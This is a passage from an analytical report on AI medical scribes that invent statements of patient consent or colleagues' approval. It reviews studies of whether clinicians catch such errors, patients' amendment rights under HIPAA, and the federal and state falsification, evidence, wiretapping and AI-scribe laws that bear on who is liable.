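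No figures exist for how often consent or approvals are invented in either AI-drafted notes or notes written by people. Berdahl and colleagues checked only symptoms and examinations, and the other two observational studies do not report whether documented discussions of risks took place. A clinic that replaces its clinicians' stock phrases about consent with an AI scribe might end up with fewer invented agreements or with more. To find out, it would have to check the old notes as carefully as the new ones, but most of the old ones have no recording to check against.

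## Whether clinicians and patients catch invented statements

An invented consent or approval does little harm if the clinician deletes it before signing. The signature rule relies on clinicians usually doing so. Experiments with AI-drafted messages and hospital summaries suggest that doctors miss many errors, although none included a planted false consent. If the clinician misses one, the patient may be the only other person who knows it is false.

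### Experiments with faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues ran the best-known test in 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians in a simulation reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained serious errors. One misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not flag urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

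At least 65% of the physicians missed each of the four errors, and between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Only one physician caught all four errors. So for each faulty draft, at least a fifth of the physicians edited the text but left the error in. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance. The researchers suspected that the many sound drafts had made the physicians less vigilant.

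Doctors may be more careful with real patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots clinicians used few of the AI-drafted replies, and nearly all the drafts needed editing. Clinicians reviewing a visit note also have an advantage over the physicians in the simulation because they were present at the visit. But medical knowledge was enough to catch the missed blood clot. An invented consent looks medically normal, so only someone who remembers the visit can tell that it is false.

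Hospital summaries are closer to visit notes. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written summaries of 100 admissions to a New York health system with those written by the patients' own doctors. Ten junior doctors had ten minutes to read each patient's chart and three minutes to improve each summary, without knowing whether AI or a doctor had written it. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the doctors' text.

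Senior doctors then compared the edited versions, also without knowing their origin. In 26% of 200 comparisons, they judged that the doctors' version had less invented or erroneous content, usually by a small margin. They favoured the AI version on this point in 9.5% and saw no difference in the rest. Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now.

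The result fits automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Small told Becker's that AI can convince clinicians its text is correct. However, the researchers did not count the errors in each account before editing, so the AI text may have contained more of them from the start. The junior doctors may not have treated the patients, and the models dated from 2023.

Other research shows that review improves drafts. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, ran a small randomised trial at a Kyoto eye department with simulated records. Experts rated the AI discharge summaries 6.0 out of 10 on average before doctors edited them and 7.8 after. For referral letters, the ratings rose from 5.3 to 8.0. The edited drafts also scored higher than documents that other doctors wrote without AI (6.9 for summaries and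 6.8 for letters). Only one expert rated each case, and an overall score can rise even if a false sentence remains.

O'Kane and colleagues cite a larger improvement in speech recognition notes, where human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often look odd on the page, which helps reviewers find them. A language model's inventions usually read well, so review may improve AI scribes' notes less.

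### What editing rates show

In the University of California, Davis pilot, doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the words in their AI drafts and left 14.9% of drafts untouched. Taylor and colleagues got these figures from the vendor, which could supply them for only 960 of the 7,545 notes. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reports on 494 notes that Abridge drafted for clinicians in Hawaii. The clinicians said that 21.1% of the notes needed no edits and that 83.6% needed changes to less than a quarter of the text.

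A low editing rate can mean that the draft was good or that the clinician barely read it. Two thirds of the drafts that the Davis doctors assessed raised no concerns, so the untouched 14.9% could all have been sound, but they could also include notes that nobody read. Suppose the blood-thinner note has sixty sentences of similar length. A clinician who found and deleted all four inventions would change only about 7% of it, less than the Davis median. Another clinician could change far more by shortening sentences and adding abbreviations while leaving every invention in place.

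How much clinicians edit a draft is only loosely related to the errors in it. The Davis ear, nose and throat specialists reported no problem above negligible risk in any of the 26 drafts they assessed, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes for which the vendor had figures. Family doctors changed 8.3%, although some of the drafts they assessed had serious problems. The specialists were probably rewriting for style or adding detail expected in their field.

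Changes in editing over time are more informative than a single figure. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking both heavily edited and unedited notes, because a shift in either could mean that doctors are reviewing notes more or less carefully. If one doctor's editing falls from 15% to 2% over six months while colleagues using the same scribe stay at 15%, the hospital should compare some of that doctor's notes with the recordings.

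Clinicians have also described in surveys how they review AI output. Among the 141 British GPs in *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41% said they corrected nearly all their AI notes and 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 56 regular users of generative AI at a Romanian hospital, most of whom used ChatGPT to write letters and discharge summaries. On average, they said they checked 70% of outputs line by line, and 64% had come across an error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted the tools more tended to check less, though the link was modest. People may overstate how carefully they check, so the true share could be lower than 70%.

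Kaiser Permanente clinicians in Oakland report that Abridge's notes are often inaccurate and need correcting, according to OECD's *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory Rollback Proposals*. That page is an AI-written summary of press coverage and gives no numbers, so it is weak evidence of how often errors occur, but it shows that some clinicians read the notes closely enough to find errors.

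Better drafts may not solve the problem. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) argues that doctors are tempted to stop checking a tool that is rarely wrong. Careful reading also takes time the scribe is supposed to save. About two thirds of the British GPs who used scribes saw 26 or more patients a day. Clinicians in simulations needed 4.5 minutes per draft, and at that rate 26 notes would take almost two hours. In the Kyoto trial, doctors who edited AI drafts were not significantly faster than those who wrote without AI.

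### Why a false consent may be easy to miss

Clinicians' edits show which parts of a note get their attention. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final versions for 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians in California. Of the 713 edited passages, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medicines and 25.9% diagnoses, and a passage could fall into more than one category. The researchers based their 11 categories on the edits, and none covers consent or a colleague's approval. The drafts may rarely have got these wrong, or clinicians may rarely have changed them. The researchers did not have the recordings, so they could not tell which errors had been missed.

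A false record of consent is probably easier to miss than a wrong dose, though no study cited here measures this. A clinician who sees "patient consented to recording" in every note has little reason to read it closely, and the sentence has no grammatical error to draw attention to it. Fox and colleagues similarly infer that readers take invented dates as a sign of diligence. Their advice on what to read closely before signing covers allergies and medicines, examinations, the patient's identity, the diagnosis and plans recorded as done, but not consent.

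A wrong dose could soon hurt the patient, so clinicians have an immediate reason to look for one. They have less reason to check a statement that the patient agreed to be recorded, because it seldom affects the next clinical decision. Other staff will, however, check for consent to surgery before the operation.

Invented approvals by colleagues may be easier to catch, since clinicians know whether they have called the colleague. But clinicians often use the note as a to-do list. If the draft replaces "Will discuss with cardiology" with "Cardiology was consulted and agreed", the reminder to call is lost, and a clinician who misses the change while signing may never make the call.

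Clinicians evidently correct some invented or overstated reasoning. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced passages in AI drafts, they added cautious wording more often than they removed it. In one edit that Guo and colleagues describe, "due to" became "likely due to". It is less clear whether clinicians would also notice a plausible reason they never had, such as fall risk in the blood-thinner draft, because they might keep it and merely add "likely".

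### Patients as reviewers

Patients can check some statements that nobody else can. The patient on the blood-thinner call knows that nobody mentioned recording and that they never said the words about bleeding risk. They also have more reason than the clinician to object, since both statements protect the clinician in a dispute. They cannot tell whether a cardiologist agreed or why the clinician chose apixaban.

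Known cases of disputed statements often begin with a patient reading the record. Jose Saucedo found the consent statement in his portal, and Rebecca Green found the statement about psychedelic mushrooms in a letter. MDLinx's *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’* (2026) describes a Reddit post by a physician assistant who had found errors in AI-drafted notes about her own care. Her clinical training made her better equipped than most patients to find them. We can't tell from these cases how many patients read a false statement without noticing it.

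The best-known survey, *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020), predates AI scribes and covered patients of three American health systems. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note in the previous year, 21% reported a mistake, and 42% of those considered it serious. The researchers did not check the reports against the visits, so some patients may have been disagreeing with an accurate note.

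That survey, which about a fifth of recipients answered, went only to people who already used a patient portal, so it provides little evidence about patients who never log in. They probably include people who are very ill, have no internet access or read little English. A patient who speaks through an interpreter may be more likely to be misquoted and less able to read the quotation. Patient review is a useful extra check, but a clinic that relied on it would give the most protection to patients who read confidently.

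Clinics could make notes easier for patients to check by sending them only the sentences about what they said or agreed to, written in plain language, so they don't have to search a long note. A message such as "According to your record, you agreed to this visit being recorded. Is that right?" would take seconds to answer. Clinics should send it while the recording still exists, and should not treat silence as confirmation.

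### The right to request an amendment

American patients who find a false statement in their medical record have the right to ask the provider to amend it under HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law (45 CFR 164.526). The provider may require a written request with a reason, if it has told patients so in advance. It must act within 60 days, and can extend that once by up to 30 days if it explains the delay in writing.

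The rule gives patients the right to request an amendment, but the provider decides whether to make it. The provider can refuse if the information is accurate and complete, if it is outside the records that the patient has a right to inspect or amend, or if someone else created it. The last ground does not apply if the patient gives good reason to believe that the originator is no longer available.

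If the provider accepts a patient's request to amend the record, it must identify the affected entries and attach or link the amendment. It must also make reasonable efforts to inform the people the patient names, and anyone else it knows has the information and might rely on it to the patient's detriment. The rule does not require the provider to delete the original sentence. Keeping it preserves evidence of what the record previously stated, but a hurried reader may see "patient consented" and miss the correction.

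When the clinician disagrees, the provider must explain the refusal in writing and tell the patient how to complain to the provider or the federal health department. The patient can submit a statement of disagreement, and the provider can add a rebuttal. Later disclosures of the disputed entry must include this exchange or an accurate summary of it. Patients who do not write a statement can instead ask the provider to include their request and its refusal with later disclosures.

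This procedure works well for a mistake that the chart can settle, such as a note that names the wrong knee. A dispute over consent may come down to the patient's memory against the clinician's, and the clinic decides whether its own note is accurate. A clinician who usually asks for consent may sincerely believe they asked this time.

The recording may be deleted before the provider answers a patient's request to amend the note. Harvey and colleagues report that Abridge deleted recordings and transcripts after 30 days, while a provider has 60 days to answer. The amendment rule doesn't require the provider to keep the audio in the meantime, so a patient who disputes a quotation should immediately ask the clinic in writing to preserve it.

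Corrections may also come too late to reach every copy of a note. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, want researchers to measure the safety of scribes after notes are signed, when small errors can build up across the record. If another hospital has received the blood-thinner note, it can refuse to amend its copy because it didn't write the original. The patient has to persuade the first clinic to correct the note, then make sure the correction reaches the hospital.

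### An experiment that would settle the question

To find out how often clinicians sign notes that falsely record consent or approval, researchers would have to plant such statements in draft notes for visits the same clinicians had just conducted. Having clinicians review transcripts of visits they did not conduct would not be enough, because the experiment also has to test their memory of the visit.

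A study could use actors as patients to test whether clinicians catch invented statements, so that none entered a real person's chart. For example, 100 clinicians could each see ten actors over several ordinary working days and then sign the AI scribe's drafts in their usual software. For each clinician, the researchers would add a false statement that the patient consented to one draft, a false statement that a colleague approved the plan to another, and a wrong dose to a third. They would check the other seven drafts against the recordings and leave them unchanged, since frequent errors would put the clinicians on guard. The clinicians would know they were in a study of documentation but would learn about the planted errors only afterwards.

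With 100 false consents, the study could estimate the share that clinicians sign to within about ten percentage points. Comparing that with the share of wrong doses they sign would test whether false consents are easier to miss. The researchers could also randomly assign half the clinicians to a version of the software that flags unsupported sentences or prompts for the name of the colleague who approved. This would show how many more false statements clinicians catch with these safeguards than with a signature alone.

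A thousand staged visits would be expensive. A health system could run a cheaper version with real visits if its software removed each planted sentence after the clinician signed but before the note entered the record. The health system would need patients' permission and a very reliable way to remove the sentences. In either version, the researchers should count a sentence as caught only if the signed note no longer contains the false claim. A clinician who changed "Cardiology was consulted and agreed" to "Cardiology consulted" would still have signed a false statement.

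## When a false statement in a record is falsification in law

A doctor who signs "Patient was advised of and consented to recording" after a visit in which nobody mentioned recording has signed a false statement. Most of the relevant laws also require a particular state of mind before that counts as falsification. A language model has no state of mind, so an AI draft can be false without anyone having lied. Courts and medical boards have to ask what the people involved knew and intended, including the doctor who signed, the managers who chose the template and the company that sold the software.

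A person with fraudulent intent means to deceive someone, usually for gain. A person can also knowingly make a false statement without wanting to cheat anyone. A reckless person is aware of a serious risk that the statement is false and makes it anyway. A negligent person fails to take reasonable care and may never have thought about the risk. Doctors who sign drafts unread are usually reckless or negligent at worst, so their liability depends largely on which laws cover recklessness or negligence.

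### The main federal and Californian laws

| Law | Required state of mind | What else the authorities must prove | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1035 | Knowing and willful | The statement was material and connected with the delivery of care or payment for it | Up to 5 years in prison |
| 18 U.S.C. 1519 | Knowing, with intent to obstruct or influence | The intent concerned a federal matter, existing or expected | Up to 20 years in prison |
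| False Claims Act | Actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard | A false claim for federal money, or a false record material to one | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty per violation |
| California Penal Code 471.5 | Fraudulent intent | The person created a false medical record or altered one | Misdemeanor |
| California Business and Professions Code 2261 | Knowing | The person made or signed a practice-related document that misstates facts | Professional discipline |
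| California Business and Professions Code 2262 | Fraudulent intent | The person created a false medical record or altered one | Professional discipline and a $500 civil penalty |

Section 1035, titled *False statements relating to health care matters* in the U.S. Code, covers private insurance plans as well as Medicare. A statement is material if it could influence a decision. "Willfully" generally means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful, so a merely careless doctor does not commit this crime. Prosecutors seldom rely on the section. TRAC's page of federal enforcement data, which has the same title, listed nine prosecutions for fiscal year 2026 as of August. The count may miss some cases in which prosecutors added the section to charges of health care fraud, a practice Law360 has described.

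Section 1519 carries a longer sentence but covers a narrower situation. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Obstruction of Justice*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly falsified a record and meant to influence an actual or contemplated federal investigation. A doctor who hears that Medicare is auditing the clinic and falsely adds "risks discussed" to an old note could be guilty, but a doctor signing an AI draft normally has no investigation in mind. The statute also mentions the "proper administration" of federal matters, which might cover a false note written to get Medicare to pay a claim, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that aim.

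The False Claims Act is a civil law with a lower threshold. The U.S. Code's *False claims* defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance of the truth and reckless disregard for it, and requires no proof of specific intent to defraud. Private individuals can sue in the government's name, so a billing coder who notices the same consent statement in every chart could start a case.

The false record must still be capable of influencing payment. Invented consent to recording rarely meets this requirement, but invented consent to care sometimes does. Medicare pays for chronic care management, the monthly coordination of care for patients with several long-term conditions, only if the patient has agreed and the practice has recorded the agreement, so an invented consent could directly support a payment. A false statement that "Cardiology was consulted and agreed" could also affect payment,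 because discussing a patient's management with an outside specialist can raise the level of decision making that the doctor bills for.

A practice that billed honestly can still become liable under the act if it later knowingly and improperly avoids returning an overpayment. Federal law generally gives practices 60 days to return a Medicare overpayment after identifying it, though they can get more time to investigate. A court can reduce triple damages to double if the practice cooperates fully and reports the violation within 30 days of learning of it, before any case or known investigation has begun.

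Two of the three Californian provisions require fraudulent intent. The California Penal Code's *§ 471.5* (2026) makes it a crime to create a false medical record with that intent, and the California Business and Professions Code's *§ 2262* makes the same act a disciplinary offence. The same code's *Section 2261* (2019) is broader and makes it unprofessional conduct for a doctor to knowingly sign a document that "falsely represents the existence or nonexistence of a state of facts", even if the doctor gains nothing and deceives no insurer. If the purpose is to support a false insurance claim, the California Attorney General lists the offence as a felony with up to five years in custody, but it again requires intent to defraud.

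### Medical boards and negligence

Medical boards can also act when nobody lied. In California, failing to keep adequate and accurate records is unprofessional conduct under section 2266 of the Business and Professions Code, and so are repeated negligent acts under section 2234. The code's *Enforcement* (2010) lets the board investigate complaints from the public, other doctors and health facilities, so a patient who finds a false consent in the portal can complain to the board without hiring a lawyer.

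The Texas Medical Board's *Medical Records* sets out what a record must contain. For examination findings, doctors must make sure that "any pre-populated fields contain current and accurate patient information". The board wrote this for templates, but it also fits AI-drafted findings. When doctors correct a record, they must show who made the correction and when, and leave the original text legible.

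To win a negligence claim, the patient must prove that the clinician owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. A false sentence that nobody acts on causes no injury, however carelessly the clinician signed the note. But suppose a hospital doctor doubts whether the patient in the blood-thinner call should take apixaban, reads "Cardiology was consulted and agreed", and continues the drug. If the patient then has a serious bleed that a cardiologist's advice would have prevented, the sentence the signing clinician didn't read is part of the cause. Experts would argue about whether a reasonable clinician would have caught it. The widespread official advice to read every AI draft would support the patient's case.

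### Three doctors who sign the same sentence

Suppose three Californian doctors each sign a note stating "Patient was advised of and consented to recording", although nobody asked the patients. Dr Adeyemi remembers that her patient wasn't asked, but leaves the sentence in because her clinic audits notes for it. Dr Brook signs without opening the draft. Dr Castro reads the sentence, which came from her employer's template, and assumes the receptionist asked.

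Section 2261 fits Dr Adeyemi's conduct closely, because she knowingly signed a false statement of fact. Proving a crime would be harder. An intent to mislead an internal auditor might count as fraudulent intent under section 471.5, but a prosecutor would have to prove she had it. A charge under section 1035 would probably fail, because insurers do not usually base payment on whether a patient agreed to be recorded. Even a deliberate lie about consent to recording is therefore more likely to lead to a disciplinary hearing than a criminal trial.

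Dr Brook did not know that the sentence was there, so it is hard to say she "knowingly" misstated the patient's consent. She could be in more trouble if the note ends with "I have reviewed this note and confirm that it is accurate", because she knows that she has not reviewed it. The audit log could help prove that, but it would be much harder to prove what she knew about the consent conversation. If a hospital adds a review line to every AI-drafted note, a clinician who signs without reading may therefore be making a knowingly false statement.

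She could also count as knowing if she had deliberately avoided finding out. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a person to believe that a fact very probably exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. She might meet that test if she refused to open drafts after a colleague warned her that the consent line was usually false, but not if she was just too busy to read them.

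Dr Castro made an honest mistake, and none of the laws in the table punishes that. A board could still ask whether her assumption was reasonable. It probably was if the clinic had trained its receptionists to ask for consent, but probably not if she had never seen one ask. Once she learns that nobody asks, she is in Dr Adeyemi's position each time she signs. But if the system adds the sentence after she signs, she never adopted it, and her employer has to explain why a signed record changed.

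### When signing unread becomes reckless

If Dr Brook signs 20 unread notes on each of 230 working days, she will sign 4,600 in a year. What she knew about the risk matters more than the number. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that liability under the False Claims Act depends on what defendants actually knew and believed. The case concerned pharmacies that reported their higher retail prices to Medicare and Medicaid even though they offered customers discounts. The justices unanimously rejected the lower courts' reasoning, which had excused the pharmacies because the pricing rule was ambiguous and somebody else might have misread it honestly.

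They also explained the two lesser forms of knowledge. Deliberately ignorant defendants are aware of a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally avoid checking. Reckless defendants are "conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that their claims are false and submit them anyway. Later discoveries do not count, because the test is what the defendant thought when submitting the claim.

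By that standard, Dr Brook may be only negligent when she first signs notes without reading them. Her position gets worse if a patient complains about an invented consent, she finds one herself, or an audit reports several in her notes. A reasonable place to draw the line would be where she has specific evidence that her drafts contain false statements that affect payment, but keeps signing and billing without reading them. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" is weaker evidence, because it appears on nearly every AI product and doesn't show how often a scribe invents a consent.

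A harder case is a doctor who never considered an obvious risk. In a footnote, the justices left open whether the False Claims Act also covers such a person, and SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court maintains focus on defendant’s subjective beliefs* (2023) observes that they avoided more nuanced questions about knowledge. A National Academies digest on construction contracts notes that recklessness and deliberate ignorance depend on the facts of each case. For AI drafts, those facts would probably include the training the doctor received, the errors she had already seen and how long each note stayed open before she signed it.

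### What employers and vendors answer for

Dr Castro's employer has less excuse than she does. Whoever approved the template knew the sentence would appear in every AI-drafted note, even after visits where nobody asked for consent. The False Claims Act also covers causing someone else to make a false record, so managers could be liable for a template they never signed, provided the sentence mattered to payment and they knew of the risk. An employer is also usually liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work.

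Pressure to work quickly could count against an employer as well. If a clinic schedules 26 patients a day, gives doctors no time to read the drafts and disciplines anyone who finishes late, it cannot easily blame the doctors for not reading them. Such pressure does not excuse a doctor who knowingly signs a false statement, but it bears on who was negligent.

Vendors do not sign the notes, treat the patient or submit the bill, and they generally tell customers to review each draft. The best-documented action against a vendor concerned its advertising. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarised hospital patients' charts. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" that were both below 0.001%, or one in 100,000. Paxton called the company's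 figures "likely inaccurate" and said they might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate.

Pieces paid no money but agreed to five years of obligations under the state's consumer protection law, according to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024). When it advertises an accuracy figure, it must explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations and harmful uses. The duty concerning accuracy figures matters because, as Fox and colleagues found, error rates depend heavily on what the reviewer counts as an error.

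The settlement protects the hospitals that buy such products more directly than their patients. It did not establish that any chart contained a false statement, and it gives no right to compensation to a patient whose chart records a consent they never gave. A hospital that relied on a misleading accuracy claim might have a claim against the vendor under consumer protection law or its contract. A patient suing a vendor for negligence would have to show that the vendor owed them a duty and that the clinician's failure to correct the draft did not break the chain of causation.

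### A consent sentence as evidence

Courts usually exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement used to prove that its content is true. "Patient consented" in a note is hearsay if the clinic uses it to prove consent. But Federal Rule of Evidence 803(6), the business-records exception, lets in most clinical notes. Someone with knowledge must have made the record or supplied its information at or near the time of the event. The organisation must have kept the record in the course of its regular activity and made such records as a regular practice.

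A language model has no knowledge of the visit in the sense the rule requires. If a doctor who was in the room read the draft and signed it that evening, a court could easily treat the doctor as the source. An unread note or a template line is more doubtful, because the information may not have come from anyone who knew whether the patient consented. The cardiology sentence adds another layer of hearsay. A cardiologist at a different practice has no duty to supply accurate information for the clinic's records, so the clinic would need a separate ground for using the reported agreement as evidence.

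The other side can also argue that the way the clinic prepared the record makes it untrustworthy. For the blood-thinner note, the patient's lawyer could present the audit log, identical consent lines from other charts and the scribe's measured error rate. The federal rule requires the opponent to show this. California's Evidence Code puts the burden on the party offering the record, so a clinic there would have to explain how it produced the consent line.

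The rules are different when the patient offers the note against the clinic, because courts generally admit a party's own statement against that party without asking whether it is trustworthy. A clinic that signed "examination normal" after a telephone call could therefore find it hard to keep that sentence out of evidence by blaming the scribe. If a lawyer shows that one sentence was invented, the jury may also doubt the accurate parts.

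A sentence can be admitted as evidence and still deserve little weight. If a template puts "patient consented" in every note, the sentence appears whether or not anyone asked, so it should not change anyone's estimate of whether this patient consented. An entry that records who asked, when, and what the patient answered is much stronger evidence, provided the person who asked made the entry.

Clinicians who cannot remember a visit may testify about their routine. Evidence that a doctor always asks before switching on the scribe can support a finding that she asked this time. A stock sentence in the note saying the patient consented appears to confirm that routine, but it is added whether or not she asked. A jury could therefore count it as a second piece of evidence when the only real evidence is the routine, which is weak.

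A record of consent is also different from informed consent to treatment. A patient who bleeds after starting apixaban could claim that the clinician failed to disclose a significant risk, that the patient would have refused the drug if properly informed, and that the drug caused the injury. The invented quotation about understanding the bleeding risk would be the clinic's best evidence against the first claim, but it does not make the consent informed if the jury believes the patient's account of the call. A clinician who explained the risks properly but forgot to record it still obtained valid consent in most situations, although the consent will be harder to prove.

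The recording could resolve the dispute if it still exists. Parties who reasonably expect a lawsuit must generally preserve relevant evidence, so a clinic that receives a complaint like Saucedo's and lets the vendor's automatic deletion continue risks a court penalty. AAOS, the US association of orthopaedic surgeons, quotes a speaker named Hill as saying that there are "no legal requirements" on how long to keep this audio. That may be true of laws written for scribes, but the general duty to preserve evidence still applies. McDermott's *All About AI Scribes* also warns that if a clinician delays finalising the note, the recording or transcript may by default become part of the records that patients have a right to access. The *Raphael* ruling on such access does not decide whether a recording can serve as evidence.

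### Recording-consent law by state

A false statement that a patient agreed to be recorded matters most legally in states where recording without everyone's consent is illegal. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* lists nine of these all-party states: California, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Montana, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and Washington. Most other states, including Texas and New York, and the District of Columbia require only one participant's consent. Federal law does too, but it does not override stricter state laws.

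In New York, the clinician can be that one participant. CHCANYS's *Summary of Research Related to Use of Ambient Intelligence Tools* (2026), written for the state's community health centres, concludes that a clinic does not need the patient's consent under current state law if its clinician agrees to the recording. It suggests collecting blanket consent from clinicians during annual training or when they join. CHCANYS thinks it may be wise to tell patients about the recording, but cautions clinics against asking for their consent unless they can make sure the scribe stays off when a patient refuses.

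In New York, recording the blood-thinner call would probably be lawful, and the invented consent would be a false entry about something the law did not require. In California, consent is the clinic's main defence to a claim of illegal recording, and the false sentence may be its only evidence of consent. If the sentence turns out to be boilerplate, the clinic loses that evidence, and the patient can argue that managers knew consent was necessary but did not make sure staff asked for it. In telehealth, the patient and clinician may be in different states, but a clinic that follows the stricter rule for every visit does not have to work out which state's rule applies.

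A patient can also withdraw consent during the visit. The California Telehealth Resource Center tells clinicians to stop recording at once if this happens. A template sentence that was true at the start could be misleading by the end if it does not mention the withdrawal.

The lawsuit against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, *Washington v. Sutter Health*, raises issues that a clinical note cannot settle. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the patients base their claims on California's wiretapping law, the federal Wiretap Act and California's medical confidentiality law. They argue that the violation happens "at the moment of interception", so deleting the audio later would not cure it. The confidentiality law sets detailed requirements for written authorisations, including the font size. If a court decides that sending audio to a vendor needs such an authorisation, a truthful record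 of spoken consent will not be enough.

Damages could be very large because courts may assess them for each violation. Saucedo's complaint cites $5,000 per violation. With one violation for each of 100,000 patients, the low end of his estimate for Sharp, the total would be $500 million. The actual total could be lower because Sharp may prove that many patients agreed, and a judge may refuse to let them all sue together.

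Californian courts also disagree about whether the vendor is an outsider to the conversation. Some treat a recording service as an extension of the company that uses it, much like a tape recorder. Others ask whether the vendor can use the recordings for its own purposes, such as improving its product. Health systems need to read the vendor contract as well as the consent form, because a right to train models on patient audio could weaken their defence.

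### Laws on AI-drafted records

Congress has not passed significant legislation on AI in health care (Holland & Knight, 2026), so most new duties come from the states. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counts more than 280 bills in the first half of the year, 29 of which became law in 20 states. Many of them concern chatbots or insurers, not clinical notes.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI "for diagnostic purposes" if they review all records created with it in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards. They must also tell patients about the use. The bill as introduced covered AI for "diagnostic or other purposes" and required practitioners to review the information for accuracy. The final text drops "or other", which narrows the duty's scope, and a House amendment made the review a condition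 of using AI.

This law would probably cover a scribe that suggests a diagnosis or treatment, but it might not cover one that only writes up what people said. Pierce's *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access*, written for the Texas Medical Association, also describes the duties as applying to doctors who use AI for diagnosis. Texas doctors therefore cannot assume that the law covers every AI-drafted note, though the medical board's ordinary record standards apply regardless.

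Where it applies, the Texas law covers carelessness like Dr Brook's. The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each negligent violation in a year and up to $25,000 for each knowing or intentional one. A failure to review can therefore be a violation even if the doctor did not know the note was false and no patient was harmed. Regulators can suspend or revoke a licence after three violations. A separate Texas law has required written disclosure of AI in diagnosis or treatment since January 2026, according to Akerman's *New Year, New AI Rules*.

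Rhode Island's law is the first aimed specifically at AI scribes, according to JUCM's *States Adopt Varied AI Scribe Laws*. Providers must review the AI-generated documentation for accuracy, tell patients when they use a scribe and let them opt out. The law avoids the gap that the word "diagnostic" leaves in Texas's. PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules* (2026) names Louisiana and California as other states with new requirements. In early autumn 2026, California's governor signed three laws that significantly affect AI in health care, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*.

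Britain reaches a similar result through a general professional duty that does not mention scribes. The General Medical Council, which registers and disciplines doctors, requires them in *Good medical practice* to take reasonable steps to check that the information they communicate is accurate. If Dr Brook practised in Britain, she would breach that duty by signing the note unread, whether or not she suspected an error and whether or not the AI had suggested a diagnosis. Most single lapses would not end her right to practise, because the council reserves its strongest sanctions for serious or persistent failures. But the council could find that she had fallen short without proving that she knew the consent sentence was false.

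### What courts have not decided

No published American decision appears to settle whether a clinician who signs an AI draft without reading it acts knowingly, recklessly or only negligently. It is also unsettled whether an unchecked sentence written by a language model qualifies as a business record. The D.C. Bar's *AI in the Exam Room* predicts more litigation over AI in health care, but those cases may end without a ruling on either question.

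In Saucedo's case, for example, a court would have to decide whether he agreed to the recording, and the disputed sentence is evidence on that point. The court could find that he never agreed and award damages for the recording without ruling on whether anyone falsified his chart. If the parties settle, there will be no ruling. Medical boards also resolve many cases by agreement, often with little explanation of how they would treat another doctor in a similar case.

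The question of recklessness is most likely to reach a court through a whistleblower's lawsuit under the False Claims Act. An employee could compare thousands of bills with audit logs and show that doctors signed notes within seconds, even after the clinic had found invented statements in earlier ones. The court would have to decide how much a doctor must know about an AI scribe's errors before signing a note unread is reckless, and whether the invented statements affected what Medicare paid.
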